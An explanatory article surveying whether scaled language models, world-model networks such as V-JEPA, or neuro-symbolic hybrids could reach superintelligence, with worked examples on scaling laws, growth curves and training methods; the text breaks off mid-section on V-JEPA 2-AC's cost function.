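# Neural networks, hybrid systems and other designs as paths to superintelligence

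## What the question asks

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work. The most capable AI systems of 2026 rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. Over the past decade, these systems have improved mainly because companies made them larger and trained them for longer. Some researchers expect this approach to produce superintelligence. Others think it will require a different kind of neural network, a program that combines networks with explicit rules, or a design with no trained network.

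### Superintelligence and the singularity

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the word to any mind that thinks far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's online explainer *What is "superintelligence"?* emphasizes "virtually all domains", so a chess program that beats every living player is far from qualifying. A person with a sufficiently enhanced brain would meet the definition, because it does not require a machine.

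Bostrom's wording leaves some doubt about which humans to compare the intellect with. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose a demanding comparison in *From AGI to ASI*. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already beat people at many things, the first AGI would be superhuman at some tasks. They require a superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every field. They illustrate this standard with tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010. The system must reliably beat them, and take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

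A system that matched human experts at everything but did no better would fall between AGI and superintelligence. So evidence that a design can reach AGI does not show that it can go further. But a superintelligence may consist of millions of copies of a system working in parallel, so a design could reach that level through numbers and coordination without any single copy being a genius.

Genewein and colleagues ground both levels in a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent π by its performance over all environments that a computer could simulate:

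Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over the environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in one of them, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations, favours the short ones, and picks the actions with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so any real system can only approximate it. AIXI contains no neural network, so this upper limit leaves the choice of design open, and the dispute is over which approximations can reach superintelligence.

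People often call the arrival of superintelligence "the singularity", a term borrowed from mathematics, where it has a narrower meaning. In a model of growth, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Hyperbolic growth reaches such a point, but exponential growth does not. Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a constant percentage rate, dx/dt = kx. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity, and the simplest case is dx/dt = kx². If both start at x = 1 with k = 0.1 per year, both initially grow at 10% a year. After ten years, the exponential curve reaches about 2.7. The hyperbolic curve, x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and its singularity is at ten years. Its first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely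 many doublings fit into the decade.

The computing power behind AI has so far grown exponentially. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold increase in "effective compute" each year. But ability need not grow exponentially as a result. If each step in ability requires ten times as much compute as the last, ability rises by only one step a year.

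AI systems that speed up AI research could produce hyperbolic growth, since each better system would shorten the wait for the next. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, discussed the possibility in 1985. Sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, because friction in finite systems normally slows growth into an S-curve long before the singularity. Nobody knows when growth from automated AI research would slow. Most writers now use "singularity" loosely, to mean any very rapid transition to superintelligence.

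### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. It multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats this through many layers. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is.

The simplest example has one weight, w, which multiplies the input. Say w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output is 3. The network outputs 1, so the loss, measured as squared error, is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes, here 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. Because it is negative, increasing the weight slightly would reduce the loss. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9. The network now outputs 1.8, and the loss is 1.44. More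 steps would bring w close to 1.5, which gives the correct output.

Large networks have billions of weights or more, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in one backward sweep through the layers. No programmer decides what a particular weight should stand for, and the network acquires whatever rules it follows by reducing the loss.

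Most language models use the transformer, an arrangement of layers introduced in 2017. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its central operation is attention, in which the network computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the corresponding values in those proportions. In "the key that opens both doors is lost", attention lets the network connect "is" with its subject, "key", even though the plural "doors" is closer. After many such layers, the transformer outputs a probability for every possible next token.

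Szeider's lecture course *Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) divides the making of a language model into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Over a limited range, this loss falls predictably as compute grows, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law.

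Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human judgements or from a checker, a procedure that decides mechanically whether an answer is right, such as a set of software tests. Checkers are important for what follows because they can reward solutions that no person has ever written down.

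A trained model can also spend more computation on a hard question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token requires another pass through the network, which takes the earlier steps as input. Genewein and colleagues use the term "test-time scaling" for this, for sampling many answers and selecting one, and for explicit search. Some of the software for these methods is outside the network. Szeider points out that a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the text it receives each time has to contain all its information about the conversation. Ordinary code, known as a harness, assembles this text, runs tools and calls the model again.

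### Symbolic AI

Symbolic AI starts from the other end. People write down facts and rules, and a general procedure draws the conclusions. A small medical program might contain this rule:

If patient P is allergic to drug class C, and drug D belongs to class C, then D is unsafe for P.

If the program is told that Ana is allergic to penicillins and that amoxicillin is a penicillin, it matches P with Ana, C with penicillins and D with amoxicillin, and concludes that amoxicillin is unsafe for Ana. It needs no training examples. The same rule works for any patient and any drug, and a doctor can inspect every step. But if Ana's file says only "came out in hives after her last antibiotic", the rule's conditions do not match and the program gives no warning.

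This approach dominated AI from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules, did as well as some specialists. But programs like it proved expensive to maintain and brittle outside their domain. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, attribute these problems to the nature of the knowledge involved. Almost no field has a complete set of written facts, and few of those facts hold without exception. Much of what people know also comes from sight and sound, which are hard to describe in logic. A black-and-white image of only 16 by 16 pixels can show 2^256 different patterns. Belle, a logician by training, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accept that a design relying on experts alone is unlikely to cope with such data unless it uses neural networks to process it. Their concession carries some weight because both advocate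 the use of symbols.

### Where control sits

Most proposals for superintelligence combine learned weights and hand-written procedures in varying proportions. A useful way to sort them is by which part controls what happens next while the system runs.

| Design | What decides the next step | Example | Kautz's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network alone | The trained weights | A language model that answers in text | 1, 4 |
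| A network that calls tools | The weights, with hand-written tools available | A language model that writes and runs Python code | Disputed, closest to 6 |
| A program that calls a network | Hand-written search or planning code | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | 2 |
| Networks and rules tightly coupled | Both, through shared symbols or through rules built into training | Logic Tensor Networks | 3, 5, and 6 as an ideal |
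| No trained network | Hand-written rules or search | MYCIN | None |

The last column refers to a classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, which *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) restates. Type 1 is a conventional network whose inputs and outputs are symbols, such as words. In type 2, which Kautz writes as Symbolic[Neuro], a symbolic problem solver uses a network as a subroutine. In type 3, a network and a symbolic program work side by side. For instance, the network may turn a photograph into a list of objects, and the program then answers questions about the list. Type 4 uses symbolic rules to shape a network's training. For instance, an algebra program may generate solved problems for the network to learn from. The network works by itself once training ends, so type 4 shares a row with type 1.

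Type 5 systems encode rules in the loss or the weights. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, add a penalty to the loss whenever an output breaks a logical formula. Gradient descent trades off that penalty against every other error, and Belle and Marcus warn that the trained network may still break the rule. Type 6, Neuro[Symbolic], would place full symbolic reasoning inside a neural system. Kautz held that no system had achieved this. His scheme is well known but not authoritative, and Scaraggi and colleagues list newer ones based on other criteria.

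Most strong systems now use tools, which fits the scheme badly. Kautz's research page *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* describes its subject as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools. Belle and Marcus also count a language model with a code interpreter as neuro-symbolic, though they leave open in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts as a SAT solver does (a SAT solver is a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a logical formula). If it does, hybrids are already the leading design, more or less by definition. That would mean little, because although people wrote the interpreter, the model wrote the program it runs, so the plan for solving the problem came from the trained weights. In AlphaGo, by contrast, people wrote the search procedure itself.

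Engineers also use "hybrid" for a network that mixes several types of layer, such as attention layers and recurrent layers. Such a network has no symbolic part, so it belongs in the top row of the table.

### Three questions in one

"Can neural networks become superintelligent?" runs together three questions on which the same person can give different answers.

One question is whether language models, scaled up much further, are enough to reach superintelligence. These models are transformers that learn first from text and then from reward. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts extend the trends of the past decade, come close to saying yes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, says no, as do Belle and Marcus. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether the present paradigm can reach AGI, let alone anything beyond it.

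A broader question is whether any kind of deep learning, meaning the training of networks with many layers, is enough. LeCun answers no to the narrower question but yes to this one, because he expects networks that learn to predict the physical world to succeed. Belle and Marcus answer no to both, and describe the limitations of purely neural models as "perhaps fundamentally irreparable".

Another question is whether people must write the reasoning structure by hand. Belle and Marcus come closest to a yes. They call neuro-symbolic methods likely necessary but insufficient on their own, and Marcus calls the approach a starting point in a separate essay, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. But they leave open whether a system could learn some or all of its high-level concepts, so they insist more on machinery for handling symbols than on the contents. The computer scientist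 Richard Sutton answers no. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods which exploit more computation keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge. Those general methods include search, though, and people write search procedures by hand. His argument therefore applies to a hybrid that puts a network inside a large library of expert rules, but not to one that puts a network inside a simple search loop.

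If language models are enough to reach superintelligence, then deep learning is enough, and nobody needs to write the reasoning structure. But even if reasoning can be learned, it might require a network quite unlike a language model, or a learning method that uses no network. A hybrid might also reach superintelligence first, even if a pure network could get there eventually. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both expect AI systems to take over much of AI research before superintelligence arrives. A language model that did this research well could design a successor with a different architecture, so the eventual superintelligence might not be a language model.

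## The case that scaled neural networks are enough

In 2017 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that progress in AI depends far more on a few basic ingredients than on new techniques. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology's exponential growth had gone about as he expected. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, he still names the same seven ingredients, among them compute, data, and the quality and distribution of the data. A summary by the website Stellar Moments also lists training time, an objective that scales, and numerical stability. In Cockatoo's transcript, Amodei says he was not writing specifically about language models, so his hypothesis also covers networks that learn from other kinds of data.

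The argument from scale to superintelligence has four steps:

1. Neural networks improve by predictable amounts as developers give them more weights, data and compute.
2. A network that predicts human text well enough must acquire the abilities that people used to write it.
3. Compute will keep growing by large factors, and at some point networks will match people at most cognitive work.
4. Companies can then run millions of fast copies, and put many of them to work on AI research, until the systems outperform any human organisation.

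On the last step, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. They suggest the central question may be whether scaling can continue long enough.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his AI Futures Project published in 2025, dramatises the same step. In the scenario, AI systems become superhuman programmers, then superhuman AI researchers, then superintelligent, all within months of each other in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that a concrete scenario gives readers events to agree or disagree with and feels more real than an abstract argument. That helps discussion but adds no evidence. In *Comments on AI 2027*, an online exchange about the scenario, a critic pointed out that the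 project's forecasters put their median dates for a superhuman programmer later, at 2028, 2030 or 2033. Someone replied that 2027 was roughly the forecasters' single most likely year.

### Why predicting text might require intelligence

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the fullest early case for the second step in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, but had much the same design. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, with no further training, an ability nobody had designed into it. Gwern took this as support for the "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weaker version,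 which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece and then scale each one.

Gwern illustrates the process by following the loss during training, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random among all possible bytes needs 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to around 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. Further gains are small and hard to get. A model that always gets the pronoun right in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes such as describing a dead character as alive ten sentences later add even less to the loss. People reach about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between models and people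 consists of everything the models fail to understand, including causes, motives and logic, so closing it would require real understanding.

A network could also lower its loss by memorising. For numbers from 0 to 999, a complete addition table has a million entries, while the method of adding digits and carrying fits in a few lines. Memorising part of the table is easier when there is little data, but with enough varied data the table grows too large to store and the general method becomes easier. Gwern expects large networks to move from memorising to general methods in many subjects at once, provided they have enough data and compute.

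He also gives reasons for doubt. The argument had long struck him as a magic trick, because many algorithms, such as AIXI, solve AI in theory but need computers bigger than the universe in practice. He also worried that logical reasoning might affect so few characters that a model would need more text than exists to learn it, or that the architecture might stop improving at a poor level. GPT-3's results persuaded him that these obstacles were weaker than he had feared. In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that the scaling curves still had not bent.

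Genewein and colleagues instead use AIXI to support the present approach. They argue that pretraining on internet-scale data approximates, with limited resources, the part of AIXI that makes predictions. Theoretical work suggests that this part could provide most of AIXI's capability, with planning and search added. On this view, the present approach faces no fundamental barrier to superintelligence. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, since a method can approach an ideal in the limit and still remain far from it on any affordable computer.

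### What the loss formula predicts

The best-known scaling law for language models comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having a finite network, and the third is the added loss from training on finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

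Training a network with N weights on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget forces a choice between a larger network and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the best N as proportional to the budget raised to the power β/(α + β). If the exponents α and β are nearly equal, that power is close to one half, so with 100 times the budget, both weights and tokens should increase about tenfold. An influential 2020 study had recommended using most of any increase for a larger network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that study's error to extrapolation from the early part of training runs.

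DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the formula's result for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as many weights and tokens. The lower rows use constants from a later re-estimate.

| Constants | Weights and tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
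| Published in 2022 | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the re-estimate. The team, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours of a published chart. The original constants fitted these points badly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The original constants also imply that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, but DeepMind used 20, which is consistent with the new constants. With the new constants, the floor is higher and a hundredfold increase in compute yields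 a gain of 0.088 instead of 0.123.

Researchers still use the formula to balance model size against data, but it predicts the loss of much larger models poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its errors outside the range of the fitted runs grow with the gap in compute between those runs and the predicted ones. Developers also deliberately depart from the formula's ratio of 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less.

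A lower loss does not show which abilities a model will have. A loss of 1.937 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average, and 1.814 means about 16%, but neither figure shows whether the larger model can prove a theorem. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, and Chinchilla's results illustrate why. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, an older DeepMind model with four times as many weights, trained with the same amount of compute. It also averaged 67.6% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. But it did slightly worse in formal logic (33.3% against 35.7%) and college mathematics (32% against 37%), where both models were not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

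Some abilities appear to arrive suddenly as models grow. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses that attribute at least part of this effect to how researchers score the models. Suppose a problem has ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate jumps from 11% to 60%. Steady improvement in accuracy per step can therefore look like a leap, but a forecaster who knows only the loss still cannot say when the leap will come. Gwern wrote in 2020 that he did not know what a further large drop in loss would bring, and that he knew of no one who did.

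### The bitter lesson and the brain

Believers in scaling also appeal to a pattern that *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses search and learning to exploit more computation. Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computing, which makes far more computation available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Methods that can use the extra computation then outperform the others.

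His first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with the addition of a learned function that estimates how good a position is. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later overtook those methods. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with networks that have very few built-in assumptions.

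These examples show that built-in knowledge has often become a handicap, but not that structure is useless. The vision networks kept convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. People chose that structure because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Sutton also picked fields in which success is easy to score. Language models only partly fit his lesson. Their training method is general, but they learn from a huge amount of human knowledge, whereas Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

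The human brain also supports this case, because it shows that a learning network of cells can produce general intelligence. Gwern adds that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains. If so, the step from ape to human may have come mostly from enlarging an existing design.

This existence proof works only if a computer can reproduce whatever matters in the brain. Most researchers accept that it can, but Genewein and colleagues mention a dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. Even if a computer can reproduce what matters, the brain shows only that suitable weights and connections exist, and gradient descent on text might never find them. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain's starting structure, while a language model usually starts from random weights.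 The brain also shows only that human-level intelligence is possible, so the argument for superintelligence also depends on the advantages of machines, such as higher speed and exact copying.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have found productive ways to use compute besides pretraining on more text. One is reinforcement learning on tasks whose solutions can be checked automatically. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 2% of its attempts. If it makes 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once. A test suite identifies the successful attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in them. After many rounds, the model may solve the problem on most attempts, and the developers can move on to harder ones. More compute thus improves the model without any new human text, though the model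 can't learn this way from a problem it never solves.

Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to match or overtake pretraining as the largest use of compute.

Developers can also scale neural networks by letting them reason for longer at run time. A model can use the extra passes through its network to try an approach, find an error and start again. Each pass takes more compute in a larger network, so longer reasoning competes with increases in model size. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect models to grow more slowly than they otherwise would.

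It is less clear whether reinforcement learning scales as reliably as pretraining. Patel told Amodei that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law, whereas researchers have published trends for pretraining over many orders of magnitude. According to Stellar Moments, Amodei replied that gains from reinforcement learning follow the same log-linear pattern on a broad range of tasks, not only mathematics competitions. "Log-linear" means that multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a roughly constant amount to the score, so steady progress requires exponential growth in compute. Amodei runs a company that sells these models, and outsiders cannot check his claim without its data.

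### How fast the inputs grow

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25). Better hardware and larger investment together multiply physical computing power by 3.75 a year, which is close to the roughly fourfold annual growth in the compute that companies have used for their largest training runs. The factor of 3 is for better algorithms, and it means that reaching a fixed level of performance takes a third as much compute as it did the year before. Researchers found this kind of decline when they measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. A newer estimate puts the factor for algorithms at about 6, which would raise the total to about 22.5 times a year.

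At tenfold growth a year, the hundredfold increase in the table above takes two years and a thousandfold increase takes three. Ten years would bring a factor of ten billion. But each of the three factors is uncertain, and their errors multiply. The algorithmic factor also describes ways of using less compute to reach a level that models have already reached, and it may not apply equally to levels that no model has reached yet.

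### The record in 2025 and 2026

Two measures track the gains in capability that this growth has produced. One is Epoch's Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on a common scale. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 142.3 for o1, released in December 2024. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, and the pace has stayed close to that since. The speed-up coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as believers in scaling would expect.

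METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The latest models have therefore reached the limit of the test, so it cannot show whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed. The answer matters to forecasters. In the online post that introduced *AI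 2027*, Kokotajlo said that his team gave some probability to exponential growth in horizons and some to faster growth.

Both trends plot ability against time rather than compute. Networks grew over that time, but training methods and harnesses also improved, so the trends cannot show how much of the gain is due to scale alone. METR's tasks also come largely from software work, where automatic tests make reinforcement learning easiest. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy institute RAND, note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data. They still count the regularity of scaling laws among the informative inputs to forecasting. The record rules out the claim that scaling stopped working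 around 2024, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the same methods will keep working up to superintelligence.

### The supply of text

Human writing may run out before then. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion weights needs about 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training budget, and one with ten trillion weights needs about 216 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. If data stay at 14 trillion tokens, the data term in the loss formula stays at 0.086 with the published constants, so even an infinitely large network could not get below a loss of 1.78, compared with 1.81 for the model with 700 billion weights.

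One reply is that models can generate their own training data. Careless use of this synthetic data can make the next model worse, because errors and repetition accumulate. The risk is smaller when something outside the model selects what to keep. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play without training on human games. Its search found better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and training on those moves improved the network, which in turn improved the search. The rules of the game determined who won, so the program could not keep reinforcing its own mistakes.

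Proof checkers and software tests play a similar role in mathematics and programming, and simulations or real-world experience could extend the method further. Genewein and colleagues think that such self-generated experience may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly, but say it is unclear how far and how fast developers can increase data production. The reply is strongest where a mechanical procedure can judge the result, and much weaker in fields such as political judgement or long-term business strategy, where results may take years to appear and depend on luck. If abilities in checkable fields do not carry over to fields like these, scaled networks could become superhuman at mathematics without becoming superintelligent.

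### Compute and better methods

Genewein and colleagues also object to the bitter lesson itself. Brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, even chess, which undercuts the argument that intelligence is largely search and so should grow with compute. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead by one more move by either player multiplies the work by 35. Ten times the compute therefore extends a plain search by only about two thirds of a move. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, reduces the multiplier to about 6 at best, so the same compute searches about twice as far ahead. Genewein and colleagues attribute breakthroughs to improvements of this kind in search, including good heuristics and learned estimates of a position's value.

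Part of this objection fits Sutton's view. He gives learning equal status with search, and a network that learns to judge positions through self-play uses compute to make search more efficient, without a chess expert supplying the judgement. But people invented the learning algorithms, and extra hardware alone would not have produced them. The effective-compute estimate already allows for such work through a factor of 3 for better algorithms, which accounts for about 45% of the yearly growth on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who extrapolates the total therefore also predicts that researchers, or AI systems that help them, will keep finding improvements at the same rate.

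Most of these improvements so far have been small changes that add up, and only a few have been as significant as the transformer. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe cannot reach AGI without additions such as continual learning and much longer working memory. They regard these as extensions of the current approach, since researchers are already pursuing them with today's kind of neural network. If they are right, enlarging today's language models will not be enough to reach AGI, but Amodei's broader hypothesis could still be correct.

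## The case for neural networks that learn from the world instead of text

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver accept much of Amodei's broader hypothesis. They expect progress to come from learning and computation, with little hand-written knowledge, but they think language models learn from the wrong material. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, wants networks that learn how the physical world behaves, mostly by watching video. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, want agents that learn from the results of their own actions.

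Advocates of this approach can still accept that language models are useful. In The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun grants that the models are getting very good at writing code and will find many more uses, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he again called language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026.

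### What a child sees

LeCun often supports his view by comparing a small child with a language model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have roughly two million fibres in total, so if each carries one byte a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes of raw visual data. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes per token, has been trained on a similar amount, about 9 × 10^13 bytes. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 500,000 years to read that much text.

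The result depends heavily on the rate per fibre, which is a rough guess. At ten bytes a second, the child would be more than ten times ahead. A bigger problem is that bytes do not measure how much there is to learn. What a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as what it saw a moment earlier, whereas writers usually leave out what the reader already knows. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason with far less sensory data. The comparison does show that developers who run short of text have another enormous source to draw on, but not that text lacks something essential.

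### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Video is harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, because its vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 entries, but a video has far too many possible next frames to do the same. Suppose a ball is balanced on a ridge and may roll left or right. A network that minimises its average squared error in pixels does best by predicting a faint ball on both sides, even though the real ball will roll only one way. The network also has to try to predict details that are unpredictable and unimportant, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

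LeCun (2022) proposed that a network should predict an abstract representation of what is missing, and not the missing thing itself. He calls the design a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied it to video at Meta, with LeCun as a co-author. Their training method works like this:

1. A program cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides some of them. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels gives 2,048 blocks.
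2. A transformer called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which are their representations.
3. A smaller transformer, the predictor, takes these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the representations of the hidden blocks.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, including the hidden blocks, and supplies the correct representations.
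5. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and the correct numbers.

If the correct representation of a block is (2.0, −1.0) and the predictor outputs (1.5, −0.6), the loss is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The largest V-JEPA 2 encoder uses 1,408 numbers per block instead of two. Because the loss measures error in these numbers rather than in pixels, the encoder can drop the leaves and keep the path of the ball.

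The encoder can also discard everything. If it outputs (0, 0) for every block of every video, the predictor can always answer (0, 0), and the loss is zero even though the representations contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. Assran and colleagues use two methods against it. First, gradient descent does not adjust the copy of the encoder that supplies the answers, so it cannot reduce the loss by making those answers easier. Second, the copy's weights slowly follow the main encoder's weights as a running average. If the average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step and a weight in the main encoder jumps from 1 to 2, the copy's weight moves only from 1 to 1.001.

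A collapsed network would still have a perfect loss, so these devices steer training away from collapse without ruling it out. Other versions of JEPA add two penalties to the loss, one if the representations vary too little from one example to the next and another if several of the numbers in a representation carry the same information. A paper listed by Mila, a research institute in Quebec, tested EB-JEPA, a small code library for models of this type, and found that each of the library's safeguards against collapse was critical.

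### Choosing actions inside a world model

A predictor becomes a full world model when it can also estimate the effects of actions. LeCun (2023) designs a system around such a model and calls the approach objective-driven AI. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts the states that would follow from different actions. A cost module scores those states, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. LeCun contrasts this design with language models, which produce one token after another and whose errors, he argues, compound.

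Assran and colleagues made a version of V-JEPA 2 for robots, called V-JEPA 2-AC, by freezing the trained encoder and adding a new predictor with about 300 million weights. They trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, without labels for the task or for whether the arm completed it. The predictor takes the current view, the state of the gripper and an action, and estimates the representation of the view a quarter of a second later. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

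A person sets the task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns this photograph into a representation, z_goal, and turns the camera's current view into another, z. If s is the state of the gripper and P is the predictor, the cost of an action a is:

cost(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖₁

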